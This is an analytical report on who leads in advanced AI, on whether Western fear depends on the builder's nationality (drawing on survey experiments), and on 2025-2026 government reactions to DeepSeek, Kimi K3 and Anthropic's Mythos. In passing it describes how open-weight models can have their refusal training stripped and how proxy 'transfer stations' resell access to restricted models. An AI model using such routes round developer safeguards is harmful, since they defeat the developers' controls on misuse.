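# Which Country Builds Advanced AI First, and Whether Weaker States Follow When It Is Cheap

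## What does the argument claim, and what would show it right or wrong?

Much of the international debate over advanced artificial intelligence is about which country will have it first. One argument comes up often in that debate, usually in parts, and it makes three claims. The fear claim is that Western countries' reaction depends on who builds advanced AI first, and that they will fear a Chinese system far more than an American one. The regulation claim is that strong states will regulate the technology heavily. The spread claim is that once the technology is cheap, it will spread to weaker or hostile states, which will rush to have it.

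The argument's claims are easy to mistake for a single claim when they are told as a story. One country builds advanced AI first, and the West is alarmed or relieved depending on which country it is. The strong states see what the technology can do and regulate it tightly. Meanwhile, the cost keeps falling until a government that could never have built such a system can afford one, and rules written in Washington or Beijing do not bind that government.

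Some of the claims could also be true without the others. For example, cheap AI could reach hostile states even if nobody in the West cared who was first. The fear claim also conflicts with the regulation claim, because a country that fears a rival has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, on this point. Amodei wants democracies to slow AI development down, but thinks they can slow only by as much as they are ahead, and so wants to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the premise, arguing that Chinese developers learn so much from American models that an American slowdown would slow them too, which would leave the United States free to regulate alone. If that is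 right, the fear claim and the regulation claim can both be true.

"Advanced AI" can mean the best models on sale today, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far outdo them. The alarming versions of the argument are mostly about AGI and superintelligence, but the evidence can only be about models that already exist.

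### Who has made the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published most of the argument in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argues from military power that a country with superintelligence would in effect have billions of automated scientists and could get through decades of weapons development in a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, so it matters a great deal who gets it. He writes, "Authoritarians could use superintelligence for world conquest", and says of smaller adversaries, "Rogue states could use it to threaten annihilation."

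His version differs from the common one in two ways. First, he does not expect the great powers to bind themselves early. He considers an international safety treaty "fanciful" because a state that broke it could gain a decisive lead within months. He wants the United States to get clearly ahead and then offer China and other adversaries a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for a non-proliferation regime. Second, he reaches the conclusion of the spread claim without relying on AI itself getting cheap. In his account, North Korea and Iran get superintelligence by stealing it from badly guarded American laboratories. He thinks it is destruction that has become cheaper throughout history, and he worries about new bioweapons that even terrorist groups could afford.

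The belief that being first is decisive has also shaped policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports to China partly to the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports the current worry that if the United States slowed down and China did not, "history's most powerful technology could be built by an authoritarian government".

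Critics doubt that the fear is warranted. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* calls the reasoning "securitization", which means presenting foreign AI as a threat to the survival of the West and its values. Burrows argues in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that using AI across an economy matters more than training the best model. Even if either critic is right, the fear claim could still hold, because it is a prediction about how people will react, and people can react strongly to a danger that isn't there.

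### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so a model at the frontier can be well behind it within a year. Developers make a model by *training* it, which means adjusting billions of numbers, the model's *weights*, until it performs well. *Running* the finished model to answer requests is a separate expense that recurs with each request. Both take *compute*, meaning chips and computing time, but a state can have enough to run a model and far too little to train one. China's difficulty is partly in making chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, American export controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips at the scale that frontier models need.

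The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can watch how people use the model, refuse requests and ban accounts. With an *open-weight* model, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that users can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

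*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that the new model picks up part of the stronger one's ability. It requires access to the stronger model's answers but not its weights. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it.

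*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to new users by any route, whether or not anyone objects. *Proliferation* is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors that others want to keep from having it. *Diffuse and Democratize*, a paper on American strategy, treats adoption by allies as a core instrument of policy, so an allied ministry's use of an American model would be welcome diffusion. The United States would regard North Korea's use of the same model as proliferation, though North Korea would presumably consider it progress.

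"The West" usually means the United States, Canada, Britain, most of the rest of Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and often Japan and South Korea, which are included as allies despite their location. Aschenbrenner's "free world" is roughly this group. The term groups these countries as one actor, but the French or German government, with no frontier developer of its own, may find an American lead less reassuring than the US government does.

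"Rogue state" is a political label, mostly American, for states that the speaker accuses of defying international rules. No treaty defines it, so speakers choose which states to apply it to. North Korea and Iran have been called rogue states partly because of their nuclear programmes, while India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, generally have not. "Sanctioned state" is more neutral, since sanctions are a matter of record. A *weaker state* is one that cannot now train a frontier model from its own resources. This category is different from the other two, and it covers most of the world, including rich democracies.

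### Four ways for a weaker state to get AI

"Building AI" or "having AI" can mean quite different things for a weaker state, and these differ in what the state needs and in who can take the AI away from it.

| Route | What the state needs | What it gets | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train its own frontier model | Chips in very large numbers, electricity, data, researchers | A model under its own control | Chip suppliers, until training ends |
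| Run or adapt published weights | Hardware to run the model and some engineers | A permanent copy, usually behind the frontier, with removable safeguards | Nobody, though the developer may keep later models closed |
| Rent access to a foreign model | Money and the supplier's consent | Use of a current model under the supplier's safeguards and monitoring | The supplier or its government |
| Steal a model | A successful break-in and hardware to run the model | A closed model as it stood on the day of the theft | Nobody, though no updates follow |

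Price is a weak barrier to renting advanced AI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output. Needing the developer's permission is a stronger barrier. Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, costs no more, but Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass its verification. Buyers can get around access restrictions, though. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through overseas proxies.

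Some practices combine routes. Distillation uses access to someone else's model to improve one's own. Renting chips abroad, as Chinese companies have done in data centres elsewhere in Asia, lets a developer train a model on someone else's hardware, but the supplier can end the arrangement. Tom's Hardware links tighter American rules on such rentals to reported delays at the Chinese developer Zhipu. The think tank IFP, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for the estimate is thin. If it is even roughly right, though, China does not hold its position by training alone, and a state with a small fraction of China's compute would start much further behind.

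### Who leads in late 2026

American companies lead, and Chinese developers, most of whom publish their weights, come next. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked that model first, with 65 points, on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. Tom's Hardware puts the best Chinese model, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, also behind models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, though a recent change of tests had lowered the Chinese models' scores slightly. Epoch AI found, in data through December 2025, that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models from any country have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Barry puts the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

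It is clearer that the United States leads than by how much. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed, although Moonshot placed the model behind the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quoted one analyst in September who called the gap "narrow and fragile". In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. Inc. Russia attributes that figure to Bloomberg Intelligence and gives 15 percent for earlier in the year. By November Tom's Hardware was suggesting that China might fall as much as nine months behind. These estimates differ partly because they use different units. A few percentage points on a test may correspond to many months of development, so both kinds of figure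 can be accurate, and a government can pick whichever one supports the alarm or reassurance it wants.

### What would count as evidence

The ideal test of the fear claim would compare Western reactions to two equally capable models, one American and one Chinese, released on equal terms. A much harsher reaction to the Chinese model from governments or the public would support the claim. Similar reactions to both, or alarm that rose with capability regardless of who built the model, would count against it. Real cases are harder to interpret because the leading American models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are mostly open, so a harsh reaction to a Chinese release may be a reaction to weights that nobody can recall. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November as a closed model, allows a fairer comparison in that respect, and a survey experiment can do better still by changing only the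 name of the country.

Qian's essay notes that evaluations over the past year consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or about to win. When Qian asked them how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. This evidence comes from one researcher's conversations and reading of the debate. The fear claim predicts that fear will not shrink while the measured gap holds, but the pattern would look much the same if Americans simply dreaded losing first place to anyone.

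In the regulation claim, "heavily" could reasonably mean that a binding rule lets a government examine a model before release and block it, and that there is some sign the government will use this power against its own leading company when it has something to lose by doing so. Voluntary promises don't meet this standard, and neither do export controls, which restrict foreigners and which a government can impose while leaving its own companies unrestricted. The claim would be weaker if strong states let capability grow for years without taking such powers, especially if they cited a rival's progress as the reason.

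The spread claim is that advanced AI will become cheap and that weaker states will then acquire it, and the first part could be true without the second. The claim would be supported if the price of a fixed capability fell and many weaker states acquired it fairly soon afterwards, with hostile states moving early and spending heavily. It would be weakened if the price fell and most governments did little, if the states that acted were those with money and competent organisations, or if sanctioned states stole the capability before it was cheap. A ministry that rents a chatbot to draft letters is part of the spread of AI, but the argument is about states that acquire something they can use against others, such as a model that finds ways into a neighbour's power grid, and that they can keep even if the supplier objects.

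## Does the identity of the builder decide how afraid others are?

The fear claim depends on states judging a danger partly by who controls it. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether they do, mostly in relation to armies and nuclear weapons, and their theories lead to different predictions about advanced AI.

### Three accounts of threat

The simplest account is that how much states fear a country depends only on its capabilities. John Mearsheimer argues for something close to this in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). A government can't be sure what another state intends, and even if it judges correctly today, those intentions may change with the next election or coup. A cautious government therefore plans for what other states could do. On this view, Germany should worry about an American superintelligence almost as much as about a Chinese one,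 because either would leave Germany dependent on another country's goodwill.

Stephen Walt's *balance of threat* theory, from *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), tries to explain why states often fail to unite against the strongest state. Walt argues that states unite against whichever state threatens them most, and that the threat depends on a state's total power, its proximity, its offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions seem. Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States during the Cold War, even though it was richer than the Soviet Union throughout. The Soviet Union had less total power, but it was close to Western Europe, had a large army suited to attack, and looked hostile.

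For AI, total power would include a country's chips and the economy around them. Offensive capability would depend more on a model's skill at breaking into computer networks than on its skill at proving theorems. Proximity probably matters less than it did for tanks, since a cyberattack doesn't weaken with distance, though Taiwan and Japan still have reason to think about what AI could do for a Chinese navy. Perceived intentions would therefore explain most of the difference between Western reactions to an American system and to an equally good Chinese one.

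In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), Alexander Wendt argues that what weapons mean to a government depends on how it and their owner see each other. His example is that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones, because the British are friends of the United States and the North Koreans are not.

Wendt's example is a good argument against the capability account, but it is much weaker against Walt, who could say that Britain's intentions look friendly and North Korea's look hostile. Walt treats intentions as something a government perceives in another state, rightly or wrongly, while Wendt thinks that states become friends or enemies through how they treat each other over time. If Wendt is right, Western fear of Chinese AI could fall without any change in Chinese models, provided the governments came to see each other differently. Walt's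 theory allows for a similar change, since perceptions of intentions can soften. Evidence about AI will therefore rarely favor one theory over the other.

For a Western government other than the American one, the accounts predict roughly the following.

| First builder | Capability alone | Walt | Wendt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ally, such as the United States | Alarm in proportion to what the system can do | Some unease, more if the system is suited to attack | Little alarm while the friendship lasts |
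| A rival, such as China | The same alarm, if the system is equally capable | Strong alarm, because great power comes with apparent hostility | Strong alarm, which would ease if the relationship improved |
| A sanctioned state, such as North Korea | The same alarm, if the system is equally capable | Strong alarm about its intentions, though its small economy limits its total power | Strong alarm even about a modest system |

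Americans' reactions are a poor test of these accounts because all of them predict that Americans will fear a Chinese system more than an American one, since a state doesn't normally see itself as a threat. Reactions from countries that would control neither system are more informative.

The answer may also depend on how capable the AI is. A government risks little by trusting an ally that has a good chatbot, even if that trust is misplaced. If superintelligence gave its owner the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects, a mistake about the ally's intentions might be impossible to correct, and Mearsheimer's reasoning would be harder to dismiss. So the builder's identity could matter a great deal for today's models and less for much stronger ones, though all of the evidence below comes from people who have no experience of superintelligence.

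### An experiment about a country close to the bomb

Governments rarely face two equal dangers that differ only in who poses them, but survey researchers can describe hypothetical ones. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) polled people in the United States and the United Kingdom about an unnamed country that was close to developing nuclear weapons. They told some respondents that the country was a democracy and others that it was not, and they also varied its alliances, trade and military power. They then asked whether respondents would support military strikes against it. Because they assigned the descriptions at random, a difference in support between the groups should be an effect of the description.

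In both countries, people were substantially less willing to attack a democracy than an otherwise identical autocracy. The difference among Americans was 11.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 5.9 to 17.0). This is hard to reconcile with the capability account, which predicts no difference when the weapons are the same. Respondents also cannot simply have taken "democracy" to mean "ally", because they read about the country's alliances separately.

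But willingness to attack is only a rough measure of fear. Tomz and Weeks found that people were less willing to attack a democracy mainly because they saw it as less threatening and thought attacking it would be more wrong. Whether the country was a democracy had much less effect on what they expected a war to cost or whether they thought it would fail. Someone who thinks it immoral to bomb a democracy may be just as afraid of its weapons, so only part of the 11.4 points can be attributed to a difference in fear.

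An effect of that size also wouldn't decide how most people react, since they would give the same answer about either country, though it would tip a closely divided public. The effect could well be larger for AI, because "not a democracy" is a sparse description of a made-up country, while "China" brings to mind Taiwan, trade disputes and years of news coverage.

The effect could also be smaller for AI, which differs from the survey's hypothetical nuclear programme. A bomb has few peaceful uses, whereas a frontier model is mostly a commercial product, and some people who worry about Chinese AI may have a Chinese model on their laptop. The survey also asked about nuclear sites that the United States could destroy from the air, but an air strike could not remove all the copies of an open-weight model.

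### Is "democracy" a cue for race?

The strongest challenge to the experiment comes from Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024), who argue in *Separate but Unequal* that Americans assume a democracy is mostly white, and that this assumption explains much of their reluctance to attack one. They start from a 2018 study by Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey, in which people who read that a country was a democracy became more likely to guess that it was rich, Christian, majority white, an American ally and a trading partner. If race does explain much of this reluctance, the claim about fear would need rewording. Western publics might fear Chinese AI partly because its builders are ethnically Chinese, and a more democratic China would reassure them less than democratic peace theory suggests.

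Rathbun and colleagues tested this in two 2022 surveys of American adults, using a version of the original scenario in which the country would have its first bomb within six months, had refused every request to stop, and had unclear motives. In the first survey, a third of respondents learned only whether the country was a democracy. The others also learned whether its population was predominantly white or non-white. The second survey was larger but left out the predominantly white version. Respondents rated their support for a strike from 1 to 5, and the table shows how far support fell when the country was a democracy.

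| Survey | Race not mentioned | Described as white | Described as non-white |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1,626 adults | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| Second, 2,659 adults | 0.56 | Not included | 0.31 |

In the first survey, information about race made no significant difference to the effect of democracy in the sample as a whole. Rathbun and colleagues then divided people by ethnocentrism, measured by agreement with statements such as "My culture should be the role model for other cultures". Among the more ethnocentric half, democracy reduced support for a strike by 0.52 points, but describing the country as non-white removed this effect entirely. The less ethnocentric half hardly distinguished between democracies and non-democracies. In the second survey, the effect of democracy was 45.1 percent smaller for a non-white country in the full sample. Democracy also reduced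 perceived threat less when the country's population was non-white, and perceived threat is closer to the claim about fear than support for a strike is.

Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the same data and came to the opposite conclusion. They point out that the racial explanation holds only if the word "democracy" makes people think a country is white, people are less willing to attack countries they think are white, and most of democracy's effect passes through these two steps. They write the total effect as α × β + γ, where α is the effect of democracy on beliefs about race, β is the effect of those beliefs on support for war, and γ is the effect democracy has by other means. If either α or β is zero, race explains none of democracy's effect.

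Tomz and Weeks found little sign that people assume democracies are white. In the 2018 study, some people described the country in their own words before anyone raised race, and others did so after questions that might have hinted at it. None of the 745 relevant answers mentioned skin colour. When the researchers asked people to guess, 16 percent thought a democracy was likely to be majority white, compared with 6 percent for a non-democracy. That is a real difference, but few people in either case thought the country was likely to be majority white. Tomz and Weeks accept that people might have racial associations they hide or don't notice, which open questions would miss.

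The evidence for β was no better. In the first survey, people were not significantly less willing to strike a white country than a non-white one (p = 0.15), although Rathbun and colleagues had predicted before collecting the data that they would be. The effect of democracy fell 19 percent, from 0.31 to 0.25, when people were told the country's race, whichever race it was, but this drop was far from statistically significant.

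The two sides disagree most directly about the version of the scenario in which the country is described as white. Rathbun and colleagues expected the effect of democracy to stay the same there, because people already assume that a democracy is white. Tomz and Weeks reply that if people normally assume a non-democracy is non-white, calling it white should change their picture of it and make them less willing to attack it. The gap between democracies and non-democracies should therefore shrink when both are white, but it stayed at 0.31. Tomz and Weeks's reasoning is correct, so a result that the original article treats as support for the racial explanation is evidence against it.

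Their case is weaker where it depends on finding no significant difference. The figures for the first survey imply a standard error of about 0.18 on the change that racial information made. The true change could be anything from an increase to a reduction of about 0.4, which is more than the whole effect of democracy, so the survey is too imprecise to show that race is irrelevant. The second survey was larger and its result was close to significance (p = 0.07), so treating the 45 percent as noise would be unwise.

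The better evidence for Tomz and Weeks is that democracy still mattered when people knew the country's race. It significantly reduced support for striking a white country in the first survey and a non-white country in the second. That is difficult to explain if people simply take "democracy" to mean "white". Tomz and Weeks therefore have the stronger case in the main dispute, since regime type itself affects Americans' willingness to attack. Rathbun and colleagues may still be right that democracy reduces that willingness less when the country is non-white. Even then, as Tomz and Weeks note, race would change the size of the effect without explaining why it exists.

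The argument about ethnocentrism has similar problems. Tomz and Weeks compared the more and less ethnocentric groups directly and found a significant difference in only one of three comparisons. The pattern disappeared when they measured ethnocentrism with two questions about ethnic groups instead of the questions about culture.

Both sides also analysed ordinary English text to see whether words for democracy appear in similar contexts to words for white people. Rathbun and colleagues found that they do. Tomz and Weeks replaced their short word lists with the US government's racial categories and found democracy words closer to Black and Hispanic words than to white ones. Kim (2026), in *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models*, also criticises the original method, but reports that an improved version produces results consistent with Rathbun and colleagues'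 finding. These results depend too heavily on the choice of words and method to settle much, and they describe how people write rather than whom they would be willing to bomb.

Race may still affect other reactions to foreign countries. *More Equal than Others* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes an experiment that used AI-generated images to vary the race of people in a hypothetical invaded country. White Americans gave less support to Arab-majority and Asian-majority countries. This result concerns sympathy for a victim rather than fear of a rival, but it is a reason not to assume that race plays no part in how Americans see China.

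India would be a better test than China, which is neither a democracy nor majority white, so both explanations predict that Americans will be wary of it. If an Indian company took the lead in AI and Western publics reacted much as they would to a British one, regime type would look like the main influence. If they reacted more as they do to a Chinese one, Rathbun and colleagues would have a stronger case.

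### Publics outside the West

In a large survey experiment in China, the public showed the same reluctance to use force against democracies as Western publics do. Because China is authoritarian, this suggests that people's trust in democracies does not come from living in one.

This is hard to explain with one version of Wendt's account, in which democracies fear each other less because they recognise each other as the same kind of state. Chinese respondents did not share that identity with the democracy they read about. Walt's account fits better, since people anywhere might think that a democracy is less likely to attack. Racial solidarity with white countries is also an unlikely reason for Chinese respondents to spare a democracy, although they could still associate democracies with wealth or powerful allies.

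But the Chinese result may not be robust. In another experiment, in Brazil and China, researchers also told respondents whether the United Nations had approved the use of force. With that information, Chinese respondents no longer appeared to distinguish between democracies and non-democracies. In both countries, UN approval affected support for force more than the target's regime did. Perhaps the two Chinese results differ because people use regime type to guess whether an attack would be legitimate, and don't need to guess once they know whether the UN has approved it. The preference for democracies looks less settled in China than in the United States, where researchers have found it repeatedly.

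The claim that people fear advanced AI more when a dictatorship builds it may therefore not hold everywhere. Much of the world's population lives outside the West, and people there may care more about whether a powerful AI system has international approval than about the government of the country that built it. This extrapolation from UN-approved wars to AI is tentative, but it suggests that the Western debate about who builds advanced AI first tends to overlook whether the system would have international approval.

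### What people say about AI

Surveys about AI are closer to the subject than the nuclear experiments, but their designs isolate the effect of the builder's identity less well. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology and national security organisation, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025. Support for building AI-enabled weapons was 39 percent, rising to 53 percent if other countries were building them.

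The Gallup question varies whether other countries build the weapons but doesn't specify which ones. The 14-point rise fits the capability account, in which any foreign weapon is a reason to have one's own. It also fits the fear claim if most respondents were picturing China, as many Americans probably were. If Gallup had asked half the respondents about weapons in China and the other half about weapons in France, researchers could have compared the answers to distinguish between these explanations.

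An older experiment does name China. For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. They gave people different arguments about an AI arms race between the United States and China, including the need to stay ahead and the danger of the race itself. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers. People leaned towards agreeing with both, and didn't seem to see much conflict between them. So naming China did not, by itself, make Americans want only to compete. Attitudes may have hardened since, as AI has become far more capable and Chinese developers far more prominent. And because everyone was asked about China, the experiment can't show whether people would have answered differently about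 another rival.

People can only react to the capabilities they think a country has, and public beliefs about AI capabilities don't match the test results. The Pew Research Center reported in June 2026 that 36 percent of respondents thought China was ahead in AI, while 12 percent named the United States. American models led on the main independent comparisons at the time. If the claim about fear concerns what happens when China gets there first, many people believe this has already happened.

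Public First, a British polling company, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of the countries, people put China ahead of the United States in AI, but being seen as ahead did not bring China more trust. People evidently judge who is strongest separately from whom they would rely on, and a theory of reactions to AI has to account for both judgements.

This is the most useful of the AI surveys for the fear claim, because most of its respondents live outside the two leading countries. Its results fit the views of Walt and Wendt, who both expect people to care about more than strength. But they don't refute the capability account, since someone who fears power itself would also withhold trust from whichever country seemed to be winning. To rule that out, a survey would have to show that people would trust the United States as the leader more than an equally strong China. Trust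 is also a broad word, since a person may distrust a Chinese chatbot because of what happens to their data and have no opinion about what AI could do for the Chinese army.

None of these surveys varied only the builder's country. An experiment that did would be the natural counterpart to Tomz and Weeks's and fairly cheap to run. For now, the causal evidence that identity matters comes from nuclear scenarios, and the evidence about AI comes from polls. Together they support the moderate claim that Western publics would fear a Chinese system more than an equally capable American one. They don't establish the "far more" in the original claim, or show how much of the difference would remain if the American system were powerful enough to frighten people too.

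### Whether officials react as the public does

Officials, not the public, make foreign policy, and they know things that poll respondents don't, such as the results of classified tests or what a foreign government has promised in private. They may also have their own interests. A defence ministry that wants a larger budget has a reason to emphasise a rival's progress, while a trade ministry may not want to offend a large customer.

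Some evidence suggests that officials nonetheless take account of public opinion, even on the use of nuclear weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes a survey experiment with British parliamentarians and with government employees in the United States and Britain. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against an adversary that had none. It also affected whether they believed their leaders would order such a strike.

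The experiment measured what officials would endorse in a hypothetical crisis, which is easier to change than what a government does in a real one. But it suggests that public fear of Chinese AI could affect policy, even if that fear is based on a mistaken belief. Officials who know that American models score higher may still find it easier to restrict a Chinese model than an American one if their voters distrust China and believe it is ahead.

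## How did governments react to American and to Chinese models?

In 2025 and 2026, American and Chinese companies released models of roughly similar ability within months of each other, and governments had to respond to both. Those responses are a natural test of the fear claim, but a rough one, because real releases differ in many ways at once, unlike the countries in a survey experiment.

### The Sputnik comparison

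When a Chinese model does well, American commentators usually bring up Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The rocket was more worrying than the satellite, because a rocket that could reach orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year, the US government set up NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress funded the teaching of science and languages.

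Historians are less sure about the panic. In *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), Robert Divine describes how President Eisenhower, who had seen spy-plane photographs of Soviet sites, thought the country was in no new danger but failed to convince Congress or the press. Kim McQuaid argues in *Sputnik Reconsidered* (2007) that ordinary Americans were much calmer than popular memory suggests. Both historians attribute most of the alarm to politicians and journalists, some of whom had programmes to promote. Americans had also known since 1955, without being frightened, that their own government planned to launch a satellite.

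### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. It seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1, for a reported training cost of about $6 million. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes "a mixture of alarm and confusion" in American policy circles, and many people called the release a Sputnik moment. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 only the month before, without comparable alarm. These two releases are the closest to a matched pair in the record, and the comparison favours the fear claim.

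Much of the alarm was about money, though. Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips for training AI, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on January 27. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if a good model could be so cheap. An equally cheap Canadian model would probably have frightened them just as much.

Governments worried more about data. Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds, and Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot because it was not satisfied with what the company told it about users' data. South Korea's regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads in February and let them resume in April, after the company changed its privacy practices. These measures applied to DeepSeek's own service, which sent data to China. They did little to restrict the model itself, R1, which anyone could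 run elsewhere. Microsoft offered R1 to its cloud customers within days of its release, but forbade its own employees to use DeepSeek's app.

The Italian regulator that blocked DeepSeek over personal data had blocked ChatGPT for the same reason in 2023. It restored ChatGPT after about a month, once OpenAI had made changes. DeepSeek told the regulator that European law did not apply to it. At least one Western authority was therefore willing to act against both American and Chinese products, and much of the difference in outcome came from how the companies responded.

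American officials also said, according to Just Security, that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that a panel of government agencies had approved putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, which bars companies from buying American technology without a licence. Seventeen months after the supposed Sputnik moment, the Trump administration was still holding off because it put trade diplomacy first and wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

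### Kimi K3

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on July 27. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot ranked the model behind the best American ones, but the American AI critic Gary Marcus thought it "largely on a par" with them, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, repeated his judgement.

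The US government reacted before anyone could download the weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and breaking American export rules. In a post on X, quoted in *White House* (Stan, 2026), he claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used more of these chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

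The accusations are still in dispute. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot told Chinese media K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. The company has not disclosed which chips it used. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation efforts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, but that doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

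According to Global Times, Axios reported on July 20 that parts of the administration had previously tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that K3 was reviving those efforts. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, but officials who feared for American innovation blocked them. Some of those officials had since left. One of Axios's sources expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban, made up of procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models.

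Many of those companies objected. On July 22, 179 startups wrote to the administration that denying them foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence", Hürriyet Daily News reports. A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared a second letter in his first post on X. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had signed that letter, while Anthropic signed neither. Thorbecke notes in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* that the second letter went further than the startups' by defending distillation as "a widely used technique".

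David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote that "The Kimi Panic needs to stop". He thought that President Trump's light regulation was working and that the United States would keep winning if it didn't burden itself with unnecessary rules.

In November, a new US rule extended American chip controls to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List, as Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reported. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who thinks the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it loses all overseas computing. These measures may delay Moonshot's next Kimi model, but they don't affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

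### Mythos Preview and the countries without access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company decided not to sell it openly. Instead, it gave access to 12 large American technology companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems first. By June, roughly 200 organisations had access, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

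Few European authorities were on the list. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the question of whether such tools would eventually reach the open market was urgent and had consequences for European security and sovereignty.

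Plattner's comment combines the fear that somebody will use a tool like Mythos to break into German systems with the fear that Germany will depend on an American company to learn what the danger is. The attacker she had in mind was presumably not Anthropic or the United States. Two others objected on grounds that do not depend on the company being American. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, was troubled that a private company controlled a model with such wide effects, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was troubled that companies were deciding how to handle the risks.

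Britain was much better placed. Its AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos Preview and published an assessment. The institute called the model a significant advance but left open whether it could break into well-defended systems. The British AI minister said that the government had acted on the findings. The Decoder attributes the difference to the technical staff and good relations with the laboratories that Britain has built up since 2023. Both governments are allies of the United States and faced the same American model at the same time, but Britain had less reason to complain because it had access.

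### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Two months later, the British lost that advantage. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos with added safeguards, intended for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

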